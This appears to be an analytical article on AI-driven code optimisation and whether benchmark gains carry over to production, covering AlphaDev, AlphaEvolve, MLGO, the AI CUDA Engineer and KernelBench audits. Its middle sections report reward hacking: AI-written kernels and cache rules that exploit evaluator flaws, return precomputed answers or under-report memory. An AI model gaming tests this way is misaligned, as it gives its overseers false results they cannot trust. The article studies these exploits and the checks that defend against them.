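The article claims that no program for sorting three numbers can have fewer than 17 instructions, based on a search through about 10³² programs. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents one with 14 instructions and another with 15. The first uses a loop. The second has no branches but looks up positions in a table, and its comparisons can put negative numbers in the wrong order. The article's claim therefore does not hold for all programs, but it may hold under AlphaDev's rules, which allowed only some of the processor's instructions and let a program read and write each memory location only once.

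Neri's third program is a straightforward C++ sort that he does not claim to have invented, and recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions. It was 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program in his tests, despite being one instruction longer. Length had predicted speed almost perfectly among the programs from Mankowitz and colleagues' random search, but it did not predict this result.

Neri's lead depended heavily on the compiler. On the same AMD processor, his program was 1.07 times as fast with one compiler and 1.25 times as fast with another. Part of the reason may be that a compiler can adapt C++ code to the code around it but must leave hand-written instructions unchanged. Neri tested AlphaDev's original instructions, while libc++ contains a C++ translation, so his results do not show that the library's routine is slower than his. His test is also a small benchmark on random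 inputs and has many of the same limits.

*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's routines inside two complete sorting programs. In quicksort, the routines for three to five items made a negligible difference on random arrays of every size, but made the program 1.5 times as fast on arrays of 10,000 items that were already in order. Using the routines for three to eight items made quicksort about 1.25 times as fast on random arrays of 10,000 items, but the benefit faded as the arrays grew.

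### What happened to the library code

AlphaDev's contribution is still part of libc++, although the code around it has changed many times since, according to LLVM's log. In August 2024, developers simplified the sorting code and merged the branchless routines with the ordinary ones under the same names. Within weeks, users reported slowdowns. Di Bella (2024) put the slowdown at about 20% for collections of 300 items or fewer, in the discussion *[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*.

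In the same discussion, Kornienko (2024) put the slowdown at 5% to 25%, depending on the type of machine. He added that sorting arrays of more than 5,000 items had become 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but that this didn't matter to his team because its production code sorted smaller arrays. LLVM withdrew the change on 20 September. Klauser (2024) restored it on 30 October in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, arguing that the gain for large inputs made it worthwhile overall.

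Both sides measured the same code but disagreed about which array sizes mattered. A benchmark that averaged results over equal numbers of small and large arrays would have hidden this disagreement.

Nobody in the discussion blamed AlphaDev's routines for the slowdown. According to Kutenin (2024), a Google engineer who helped develop the newer sort, the simplification had fixed a problem introduced on 1 February 2023. If that problem caused the slowdown on large arrays, by a factor of 1.3 to 2, it far outweighed AlphaDev's gain of about 1% there. The problem went unnoticed for more than a year, even though LLVM had a benchmark that could measure sorts of that size.

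Kutenin also provides a rare comparison between a sorting benchmark and production, though for a change that engineers designed without AI. They replaced the step that splits large arrays with a version that avoids branches. LLVM's description of the change reports up to 50% better performance on the library's benchmark. Kutenin says that when Google first rolled it out, the improvement across its machines was 10% to 15%, although benchmarks had suggested "much more". He presumably means time spent sorting, since sorting can hardly account for that much of Google's total computing. He attributes the gap to benchmarks keeping their data in fast memory.

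Production can also reveal errors that a benchmark misses. According to LLVM's log, an earlier optimisation of the sort function caused some programs to read memory outside their arrays. The fault was in the programs, which supplied inconsistent rules for comparing items, but the old code had run without this error. LLVM removed the optimisation from one release while its developers added optional checks.

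### Would a program run faster with AlphaDev's sorts?

Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call these routines trillions of times a day. This indicates how widely the routines are used, but not how much time they save. The team measured the small routines and the library's sort function, but not programs that call it.

If a program spends 5% of its time sorting arrays of 262,144 items, an average gain of 0.9% on those sorts would cut its total running time by less than 0.05%. If it spends that 5% sorting arrays of 16 integers, where the routines saved 3% to 11%, its running time would fall by 0.1% to 0.5%. If it sorts five integers at a time instead, the saving would be 3% to 4%. These rough estimates from the benchmark figures assume that the gains carry over in full, which Kutenin's comparison makes doubtful.

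AlphaDev also found a routine for decoding numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. It was about three times as fast as the existing open-source version on single values. But decoding numbers is only one part of reading a message, and the article does not report how much faster whole messages could be read. The correctness test used 80 inputs that covered common uses and was less thorough than the test for sorting.

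### How a 23% gain became 1%

Published results for a matrix multiplication kernel tuned by AlphaEvolve include its effect on the total time to train Gemini, Google's LLM. Training an LLM requires multiplying very large matrices, which the kernel divides into smaller blocks called tiles. Small tiles increase the data that must move in and out of the chip's fast memory, while tiles that are too large do not fit. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that chooses the tile size for any matrix shape. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with one written by experts, and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Google has put the rule into production.

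Most of the difference is simple arithmetic. If a component takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

share of total time saved = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

With *s* = 1.23, the kernel takes 18.7% less time. For that to cut training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%, of the total. If "23% speedup" instead means that the kernel took 23% less time, its share was about 4.3%. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have shortened training by only 4% to 5%.

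This estimate depends on what the average covers. Suppose one matrix shape takes 90% of the kernel's time and becomes 10% faster, while another takes the remaining 10% and becomes 36% faster. The simple average is 23%, but the kernel's total time falls by only 11%, so the kernel would need to take up 9% of training time to save 1% overall. An average weighted by how often each shape occurs would predict the end-to-end gain better. The published 1% is also rounded, and Novikov and colleagues do not explain whether they timed complete training runs or calculated the saving from the kernel's share of training time.

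A saving of 1% is still valuable on a very large training run. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. The benchmark was a fairly good proxy because it used real chips and held-out matrix shapes from actual users. The 23% was misleading only if someone took it for a gain in training speed.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel, but the end-to-end gain is unknown. FlashAttention is a common way to compute attention, the step in which an LLM relates the words in a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output for one FlashAttention configuration, which serves a model on GPUs. The kernel became 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. The team checked each edit on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final version was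 correct for all inputs.

Novikov and colleagues do not report whether Google deployed this version or how much faster the model answered requests. If the kernel took 20% of the time for a request, the same formula would give a saving of about 5%, or about 10% if it took 40%. The result also applies to only one configuration. A different model or a new compiler version could produce different code, and the edits might then need to be redone.

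A local gain can also disappear because a later tool would have made the same improvement. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit design for an upcoming TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns such designs into logic gates independently made the same improvement, so the finished chip probably gained little from the edit. The same can happen with ordinary programs, because compilers already remove many kinds of wasted work. Developers therefore have to compare the compiled programs, not just the source code, before and after an edit.

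### Learned rules inside a compiler

Machine learning can replace a rule that a compiler applies to every program, instead of editing one program. MLGO, a system Google built for LLVM, does this for two kinds of decision.

The first is inlining, where the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This removes the overhead of the call and can allow further simplifications, but too many copies make the program larger. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Qian and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to make inlining decisions that reduce program size. They reported that programs were up to 7% smaller than with LLVM's standard settings for small code. The network also kept working well on the same software after developers had spent months changing it.

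Code size is an unusually good target for this kind of search because the same compiler produces the same number of bytes from the same source code each time, whatever the state of the cache. A saving in one compiled file may still not reduce the finished program by the same amount, mainly because linking, the final step of the build, joins the compiled files and can discard duplicate or unused functions.

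The second decision is register allocation, which determines which values stay in the processor's few fastest storage locations. The goal is speed, but timing a large program after every training step would take too long. LLVM provides a score that counts operations such as loading and storing values, with more weight given to code that is likely to run often. Like AlphaChip's proxy cost, this score has no unit that can be compared directly with deployed performance. In a 2022 account of MLGO, Qian and Trofin reported that the learned rule let a set of Google's large data-centre applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. The gain is modest, but it was measured on whole applications, and AlphaDev's sorting routines still lack such a measurement.

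## Can a design score well without doing the job better?

Yes, a design can score well by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. Automated searches have produced cache rules that used more memory than they declared, and a GPU program that scored a 374-fold speed-up by returning its input unchanged. Fixing an evaluator's known flaws makes such cases rarer, but new exploits have repeatedly got past strengthened tests.

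### Lucky scores and evaluator exploits

Repeating a measurement will usually expose a lucky score. If a program ran 5% faster than usual because the machine happened to be idle, a second run will probably bring its score back down. But a program that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator will usually get the same score every time.

Design-specific errors also remain when an evaluation is repeated, and they can be hard to distinguish from exploits. A scheduling rule whose score benefits from such an error may still be a good rule, whereas an exploit would show no gain in a correct evaluator.

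A search can find an exploit that nobody intended. Suppose an LLM mistakenly writes a program that skips half of a calculation. The program runs faster, and if the correctness test misses the omission, the program gets the top score. The search then includes it in later prompts, and the LLM copies the mistake into new candidates.

Some LLMs do seem to look for flaws in the scoring system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast GPU program. Its program located the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. A program that exploits a flaw gets the same score whether it does so by accident or on purpose, so a search will keep it either way.

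### Cache rules that under-reported their memory

Dwivedula and colleagues, who developed Vulcan, also had an LLM, Claude Opus 4.5, write complete cache rules, including all the bookkeeping. It wrote fifty rules, one after another, for the cache simulator libCacheSim. The evaluator ran each rule on ten recordings of storage requests and compared it with first in, first out (FIFO), which removes whatever has been in the cache longest. Later prompts included the best rules so far.

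Many cache rules keep data about each stored object, such as how often programs have requested it, and this data takes up memory. libCacheSim counts the data against the cache's memory budget, but it relies on each rule to declare how many bytes of data it keeps per object, and all fifty rules declared too few.

Suppose the budget is 1 gigabyte and each object takes 200 bytes. A rule keeps 40 bytes of notes per object but declares only 16. The simulator counts 216 bytes per object, so it lets the rule store 4.63 million objects. With the full notes included, each object takes 240 bytes, so the cache uses 1.11 gigabytes. If the rule declared all 40 bytes, it could store only 4.17 million objects.

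The rule can therefore store 11% more objects than its budget allows, and a larger cache usually misses fewer requests whatever rule it uses. FIFO needs few or no notes, so it gains no comparable advantage. The evaluator is in effect comparing a new rule in a larger cache with an old rule in a smaller one. The size of the advantage depends on the workload, and with 4,000-byte objects the same false declaration would allow only 0.6% more objects.

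The evolved rules scored 3% to 5.1% better than FIFO, and Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the evaluator not penalizing memory use. Rules with memory-safety bugs, which can crash a program or corrupt its data, also passed because the tests ran only some of the code. These bugs count as exploits only if they raise the score.

A gain of 5% does not look suspicious, and the team found the under-reporting by reading the code. It then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, a more capable coding agent that could explore the simulator's source code and run tests before submitting a rule. The ten rules it produced scored 36.4% to 46.8% better than FIFO and did not use the memory loophole. But the best rule overwrote data that rules are only allowed to read, and the second-best could release the same piece of memory twice, in a function that the evaluator never ran. The evaluator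 did not detect these faults either. In Vulcan itself, people write the bookkeeping code.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses LLMs and evolutionary search to write fast GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

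The evaluator was KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task is to write a kernel that computes the same result as given PyTorch code, but faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those. It also reported speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few operations.

Outsiders who tested the published kernels could not confirm the speed-ups. The main reason was a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code, which a Twitter user called main_horse helped to identify. The flaw let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, wrote that the system had in effect graded its own work.

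Sakana admitted the problem within days. In a statement reproduced on a notes page called *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. An amended version of the original report credits main_horse and says the memory exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases", but keeps the 50-fold claim. It also says the team checked its top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code, so these checks either missed the exploit or came too late.

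In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in which they ran an updated system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had achieved false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

A few such kernels can double an average. If 193 tasks had a true average speed-up of 1.49 and the other seven had false speed-ups of 50, the average would be about 3.2. The median would hardly change, so the February median of 1.52 may be closer to the truth than the headline claims. The 1.49 comes from a new run with different LLMs, so it is not a corrected figure for the February kernels.

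Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel under several conditions. On this benchmark, the system's kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The method can therefore produce real gains, though far smaller than the company first claimed. Other researchers now screen the February kernels before using them. For each of 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) starts with the fastest supposedly correct kernel and rejects kernels until one passes a review for gaming.

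### What audits of KernelBench found

Some flaws were in the tasks. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) removed 45 of the 250 tasks, although KernelBench's developers put the number at 43. One type of task applied softmax to a list of numbers and then took the average. Softmax turns *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/*n*. A kernel could produce the correct output by returning this constant without reading its input.

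The evaluation code also had flaws. *Kevin* (2025), which describes an LLM trained to write kernels, reports that KernelBench ran the PyTorch code just before the new kernel, and that the kernel's output could reuse the memory that had held PyTorch's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass, because the correct values were already there. The fix was to run the new kernel first.

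Timing caused problems too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, the developers' account of their repairs to the benchmark, describes kernels that ran where the timer could not detect them. Many of the original tasks were also so short that the fixed time needed to start a kernel made up most of the measured time. The developers enlarged one task so that it took about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

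Later audits give rates. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents as exploits, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interfering with the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work outside the timed period | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
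| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

These are only the exploits that the benchmark's checks detected, so the true rate may be higher.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels from seven LLMs under stricter conditions. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speed-up of 1.43 times on the standard version of KernelBench. In the stricter test, this fell to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

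Most of the fall came from a fairer baseline. The standard test runs PyTorch without a setting that lets it use the GPU's fastest circuits for multiplying matrices. A kernel that used those circuits could therefore appear much faster than PyTorch, even though any PyTorch user can turn them on with one line of code. On tasks that combine several operations, turning on the setting cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88. Stricter correctness tests then reduced it to 0.85. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on these tasks, so it can beat a well-configured baseline.

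The stricter correctness tests changed the results on 14% of the problems, including 2.4% that the new baseline also affected. They kept each input's dimensions but made its values larger, smaller or negative. This exposed the kernel with the 374-fold speed-up. Its task was to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used no negative numbers, so the right answer was always the same as the input, and GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged. In a real neural network, it would give wrong results whenever an input was negative. Some kernels failed these tests because of ordinary numerical errors, not exploits. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier audit that found KernelBench's tests overstated correctness by 31% on its simplest tasks.

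### Do stronger tests solve the problem?

One reply to these findings is that exploits are easy to see and better tests can stop them. The most extreme cases support this. A 374-fold gain over a mature library is suspicious enough that someone will probably read the code, and outsiders exposed the Sakana exploit within days. Some fixes are simple, such as changing the order in which two programs run.

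Repairing an evaluator can greatly reduce the number of exploits. After improving the baseline and the correctness tests, Zhang and colleagues had two LLMs review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged six of these, and a manual check confirmed that four, or 0.9% of the 453, were exploits. The four exploits stopped working when the team regenerated the kernels without showing the generating LLM the test inputs. The count excludes any exploits that only one reviewer, or neither, flagged.

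*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an earlier project in which one AI agent attacked evaluators, a second repaired them, and a third confirmed that legitimate solutions still passed. The attacker could exploit 16% of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks using only the task descriptions. On KernelBench, the repairs reduced the attacker's success rate from 62% to 0%.

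The 62% is probably higher than the rate in an ordinary search, because the attacker was trying to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), a similar project, instructs the attacker to reduce its measured running time "by any means necessary". The 0% covers only the attacks that the agent tried. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* argues that developers testing a repair should examine fresh attempts as well as replay old exploits.

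Experience with KernelBench supports that advice. Stanford Scaling Intelligence writes that new exploits emerge after each repair and are often harder to detect. In January 2026, a kernel written by an agent from the company Wafer scored a 104-fold speed-up while reading meaningless data from memory. It passed the company's defences until engineers added a check for consistent output, according to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026). Sakana said in February 2025 that it had strengthened its evaluation code, but the September study still found false speed-ups of up to 120 times on the original tasks.

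A stronger test may also check for the wrong thing. Testing inputs of different sizes is a common improvement, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it would not have caught the ReLU kernel, which took its shortcut only when the input had the exact dimensions used in the benchmark and otherwise computed the function correctly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied exploits in ordinary programming problems and found that held-out tests hardly improved detection. An LLM reviewing the solutions was much better at spotting clear cases.

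Developers have begun to treat exploits as a permanent risk. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes defences in its specification instead of relying on later reviews. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an evaluator that still guards against kernels reusing the correct answer from memory, the flaw that *Kevin* reported in 2025. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) argues that testing a kernel by itself can never fully show how it will behave inside a complete program.

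Exploits that produce small gains are the hardest to notice. Few people would question a cache rule that is 4% better than FIFO, or a kernel that is 1.3 times as fast because it uses slightly less precise numbers. A search does not need many candidates to find an exploit. At the 14.5% exploit rate in *SOL-ExecBench*, 20 independent candidates would have a 96% chance of including at least one exploit.

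## Which checks before release catch a false gain?

No single check catches every false gain. Testing a design on new data exposes overfitting, but finding a flaw in the evaluator requires a different evaluator or a real system. Accurately re-measuring a shortlist takes little extra work and removes most of the harm from inflated scores, as long as the proxy puts good designs on the shortlist.

The table lists five checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

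| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out workloads | Overfitting to the data used in the search | Flaws in the evaluator |
| A second evaluator | Errors and exploits specific to the first evaluator | Errors that both evaluators share |
| Accurate re-measurement of a shortlist | Inflated scores among the leaders | Good designs that the proxy ranked too low |
| A trial on part of the system | Differences between tests and real use | Very small gains and rare faults |
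| Monitoring after release | Changes in the workload and slow or rare faults | Anything that nobody measures |

### New workloads, same evaluator

The easiest check is to run the chosen design on data that the search never used. Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, did this with an evolved rule for choosing database indexes, which are stored lookup structures that speed up some queries but take up space. They ran the search on one public benchmark, TPC-DS, and then tested the rule on another, TPC-H. Queries took 6.3% less time with the evolved rule than with the best existing rule on TPC-DS and 5.8% less on TPC-H, so nearly all of the gain carried over.

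A held-out test is weaker if its data closely resemble the data used in the search. In another experiment, the same team evolved a policy for rewriting queries into faster forms. Each query template came in two versions that differed only in the values they looked up. The search used one version of each template, and the reported averages cover both. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the policy would handle an unfamiliar kind of query.

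An average over held-out data can also hide cases where the new design does worse. Karimi and colleagues used two days of records to search for rules for admitting requests to a graphics processor, then tested the rules on five later days. The rules did worse than first-come, first-served on 7.5% of request streams, mostly short ones. They turned away low-value requests to wait for better ones, and short streams often ended before the better ones arrived. Adding harder examples to the search did not help much, and the resulting rules still did worse on 7% to 10% of streams.

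Changing the score worked better. For each stream, Karimi and colleagues calculated the difference in cost between the new rule and the old one, then used the average of the worst 5% of these differences as the score. If that average is an improvement, the average over all streams must also be an improvement. Rules selected this way gained 12% on average instead of 30%, but they did worse than the old rule on fewer than 0.01% of the held-out streams.

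The team then tested the final rules from 35 searches, covering seven tasks, on fresh workloads. In 24 of the 35 cases, it could certify with 99% confidence that the new rule was better both on average and in the worst cases. The certificate applies only while the workload resembles those in the test.

Held-out data also can't expose a fault in the evaluator. In one case study in *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues searched for cheap ways to copy data to several cloud regions. Some programs cut the cost by 90% because they didn't send all the data. An evaluator that doesn't check for missing data would report the same saving on any new set of transfers. More data also would not have exposed the under-reported memory use in the cache rules that Dwivedula and colleagues studied.

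The held-out data must also stay out of the design process. If developers revise a rule each time it fails the test and keep the version that passes, they are selecting on the test data, which inflates the final score too.

### A second evaluator

A second evaluator can catch an error that the first one makes every time, but only if the two were built differently. For example, *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) trains a control policy in a fast simulator, then tests it, without further tuning, in a more realistic one with different dynamics and assumptions. A policy that relied on a quirk of the fast simulator would probably do worse in the realistic one.

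Two simulators can still share a mistake. If both replay the same recording of jobs and it leaves out the busiest hour, neither will show how a design performs during that hour. Both may also omit the same delay because it is hard to model. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence only if their inputs and assumptions differ.

The real software can serve as the second evaluator if it is fast enough to run a few times. Policies evolved in *AgentServeSim* (2026), a simulator of systems that run LLM agents, also work unchanged in vLLM, a widely used program for serving LLMs, so it is easy to repeat a comparison there. One of the evolved policies reduced the average job time by only 0.5% in simulation, a gain that even a small difference between the simulator and vLLM could reverse.

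### Can an LLM tell when a simulator's flaw matters?

Having an LLM review a simulator's code would take less work than building a second simulator. *SIRIS*, by Hwang and colleagues, tests whether LLMs can do this well enough to choose the right design. The study introduced flaws into a simulator of systems that serve LLMs. In each of the 58 problems, an LLM must choose the best of four designs for a given workload. It can read the altered simulator's code, settings, predictions and logs, along with an accurate description of the system, and it reviews its choice once.

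The problems form the 29 pairs described earlier. In each pair, the flawed simulator recommends the same design for two workloads but is right for only one. An LLM that always accepted the recommendation would solve half of the problems, but never both problems in a pair.

In one pair, the designs are rules for sending requests to servers. When several requests begin with the same text, a server can save its work on that text and reuse it. The flawed simulator rounds the reusable text down to a multiple of 256 tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes), while the system it models counts in blocks of 16. The flaw makes reuse look less valuable than it is. The table compares two of the four rules by the time, in seconds, within which 95% of requests finish:

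| Workload | Rule | Flawed simulator | Original simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests 5 milliseconds apart | Choose the least busy server | 1.050 | 0.703 |
| Requests 5 milliseconds apart | Choose the server with the most reusable work | 1.597 | 1.233 |
| Requests 22 milliseconds apart | Choose the least busy server | 0.326 | 0.230 |
| Requests 22 milliseconds apart | Choose the server with the most reusable work | 0.552 | 0.180 |

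When requests arrive quickly, avoiding queues matters most, and the least-busy rule performs best in both simulators. When they arrive more slowly, reuse matters more and the reuse rule is better, but the flaw hides this by tripling the rule's estimated time. Thirteen LLMs attempted each problem three times. They correctly kept the recommendation in 36 of 39 attempts on the first workload, but found the right replacement in only 15 of 39 on the second.

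Each LLM had 87 attempts at solving a pair of problems. GPT-6 Astra solved both in 79 attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol solved both in 65, and the next best, Grok 4.7, solved both in 37.

Across all the models, 1,238 responses identified the flaw, but 319 of these, about a quarter, still chose the wrong design. In 190 cases the LLM kept a recommendation that the flaw had made wrong, and in 102 it abandoned one that was still right. In the other 27, it correctly rejected the recommendation but picked another wrong design. For the eight models whose losses the team measured, response time typically rose by 14% when the model abandoned a good recommendation and by 24% when it kept a bad one.

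The better answers estimated how much the flaw affected each design. In two attempts at the same problem, GPT-5.6 Terra found the rounding error. One attempt compared the lost reuse with the shorter queues and kept the right rule, while the other counted only the lost reuse and switched to a worse rule. On a different problem, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected the simulator's estimate for one design from 2.83 to about 3.03 seconds, which matched the original simulator, and showed that the design was still the fastest.

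Telling an LLM to look for flaws can make it more suspicious of good recommendations as well as bad ones. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the system description, it identified the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It then rejected more bad recommendations and solved 59 of the 87 problems that had one, up from 34. But it also rejected more good recommendations, and its score on the problems where the recommendation was right fell from 76 to 60. A smaller experiment used a more specific instruction, which was to compare the flaw's effect on each design before deciding. The number of pairs the LLMs solved rose from 31 to 37 out of 60 in one batch and from 30 to 37 in another.

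These results come from one field and one family of simulators. The team also chose flaws that a careful reader could find by comparing the code with the description, but real simulators may have errors that nobody has documented. The answers counted as correct come from the original simulator, which is itself imperfect. Hwang and colleagues also compared four scheduling policies on two real graphics processors. Both versions of the simulator picked the policy that had the shortest delay before a response began, so this test did not include a case where overruling the simulator improved real performance. For now, an LLM's review can help researchers decide what to measure next, but they still need to measure it.

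### Re-measuring a shortlist

Developers can use the proxy to choose a shortlist, then measure every design on it more accurately. Running the leading chip layouts through full design software is one example. In the earlier model, where a design's true value and the evaluator's error both follow a standard normal distribution, this is very effective. With 1,000 candidates, the average results are:

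| Method | True value of the chosen design |
|---|---|
| Take the highest proxy score | 2.3 |
| Accurately re-measure the top 5 and take the best | 2.9 |
| Accurately re-measure the top 20 and take the best | 3.1 |
| Accurately measure all 1,000 and take the best | 3.2 |

The top 20 candidates by proxy score have an average true value of about 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the best design on the shortlist has a true value of roughly 1.7 + 1.9 × 0.75, or 3.1. If each accurate measurement takes ten hours of computing, measuring the shortlist takes 200 hours and measuring every candidate takes 10,000.

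The shortlist includes the best candidate only about 60% of the time, but it usually includes another that is nearly as good. A proxy is therefore good enough for shortlisting if it ranks some excellent designs near the top, even if it can't identify the best one.

The benefit is smaller if the second measurement is also inaccurate. Suppose its errors are as large as the proxy's but independent of them, and developers choose the design with the highest average of the two scores. That design is worth about 2.6, but its average score is about 3.9. To get an unbiased estimate of the gain, developers need to measure the chosen design again and use only the new score. If the second evaluator repeats the proxy's errors exactly, the chosen design's value stays at 2.3.

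A shortlist fails when the proxy scores good designs too low to make the list. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 candidates use an unusual approach that makes them 2 points better on average, but the proxy scores them 3 points too low. Usually none of them reaches the top 20. The best design on the shortlist still has a true value of about 3, while the best of the unusual ones has a true value of about 4.5. Measuring the shortlist will not reveal the mistake, because it gives accurate results only for designs that the proxy scored highly.

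Cheng, Ng and colleagues found this weakness in a real proxy, the database's own estimate of how much work queries will take, which is usually used to judge index-selection rules. On TPC-H, one existing rule reduced the estimated work by 49.7% and another by 42.6%, but queries took about 8% longer with the first. The estimate counts every page of data as a disk read, even when the page is already in memory. On TPC-DS, the team's evolved rule gave up about 9 percentage points of estimated savings but still made queries faster, so a shortlist based on the estimate could easily have excluded it.

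Developers can guard against this by measuring a few designs that the proxy ranks low but that work differently from the leaders. In the example with 100 unusual candidates, the best of five picked at random would be worth about 3.2, slightly more than the best on the ordinary shortlist. Finding one that good would also show that the proxy was wrong about the whole group.

Exploits can cause a different failure by filling the whole shortlist. If only one of the 20 candidates has an exploit, accurate measurement will expose it and leave the other 19 to choose from. But an evolutionary search copies its high scorers, so all 20 may use variants of the same exploit. Measurement will then show that none of the designs is good, and the developers must fix the evaluator and search again.

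### Repairing the simulator during the search

Developers can also use measurements of a shortlist to improve the simulator. The simplest approach is to calibrate it by adjusting it until its results match those of the real system. Calibration should cover several designs that work in different ways, because a simulator that matches the real system on one design may still make errors on others.

Cheng, Ng and colleagues automated this process for PostgreSQL, an open-source database. PostgreSQL keeps some pages of data in memory, and when the memory is full, a policy decides which page to remove. Testing one new policy in the database takes over an hour, including about three minutes to rebuild the software, 30 to load the data and 30 to run the queries. The team therefore searched for policies using a simulator and let an LLM revise the simulator between rounds of the search.

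In each of five rounds, the LLM produced several versions of the simulator, and a separate search of 50 iterations evolved policies in each one. The system then installed the best policies in PostgreSQL and measured their performance. It ranked the simulators by how well their policies performed in the real database and used the results to guide the next revision.

The first simulators were either too restrictive or too permissive. One copied PostgreSQL's memory manager closely but left out how far queries had read through large tables. The best existing policies use this information to predict which pages a query will need next, so the search could not discover anything similar. Others let policies examine every page in memory before removing one, which is impractical in the real system.

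Giving the LLM the code and measured performance of three known policies helped with both problems, because it showed what information a good policy needs and what PostgreSQL can do. The measurements also showed that the share of requests served from memory was not a good enough score, because it ignored how long different operations take. Removing a page with unsaved changes takes about 200 microseconds because the database must write it to disk first, while reading a page in sequence takes about 20. The final simulator included these delays. The best policy found with it increased the share of requests served from memory by up to 19.8% over the best existing policy, and reduced disk traffic by up to 11.4%.

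The team measured both gains in PostgreSQL, so the results do not depend on the simulator being right. The gains may still be somewhat overstated, because the final test included the queries used in the search, and PostgreSQL results had already influenced which simulators and policies the team kept. A test on a different set of queries would have been more independent.

The risk of a false gain is greater when one search can change both the designs and the evaluator without an outside check. If the search ranked simulators by the scores their policies achieved in simulation, it would favour simulators that overstate performance. Scores would rise every round while real performance stayed the same. Ranking simulators by PostgreSQL results avoids this. Hwang and colleagues recommend keeping a reference that does not change with the simulator, and recording the designs and evidence at each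 step.

The method in *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) trains a robot's control policy while updating a simulator that predicts video of the robot's actions. The researchers tested the simulator separately from the policy's success by comparing its predicted frames with the true ones on held-out examples. Updating the simulator raised a standard measure of image accuracy from 22.4 to 25.9 decibels. This is good evidence that the simulator improved, although more accurate frames don't guarantee that it ranks policies correctly.

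Making an evaluator more consistent can make it less realistic. In the index-selection experiment, repeated timings of the same rule varied by more than the differences between rules. The LLM reduced this noise by having the system warm up and time each query separately, which leaves out much of the competition for memory between queries in a busy database. Cheng, Ng and colleagues used a similar warm-up procedure in their final test, so the 6.3% gain may not carry over fully to a database running many queries at once.

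### A trial with a control group

A trial uses the new design on part of the live system and leaves the rest on the old one. If developers assign machines to the two groups at random, both groups face the same changes in demand. The difference in their performance then estimates the effect of the new design, including effects that no simulator modelled. Google's pilots of its NILAS scheduler worked this way, with the scheduler running on half of a pool of machines.

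Small gains require large trials. Suppose developers compare groups of clusters, and the output of similar clusters varies with a standard deviation of *σ*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

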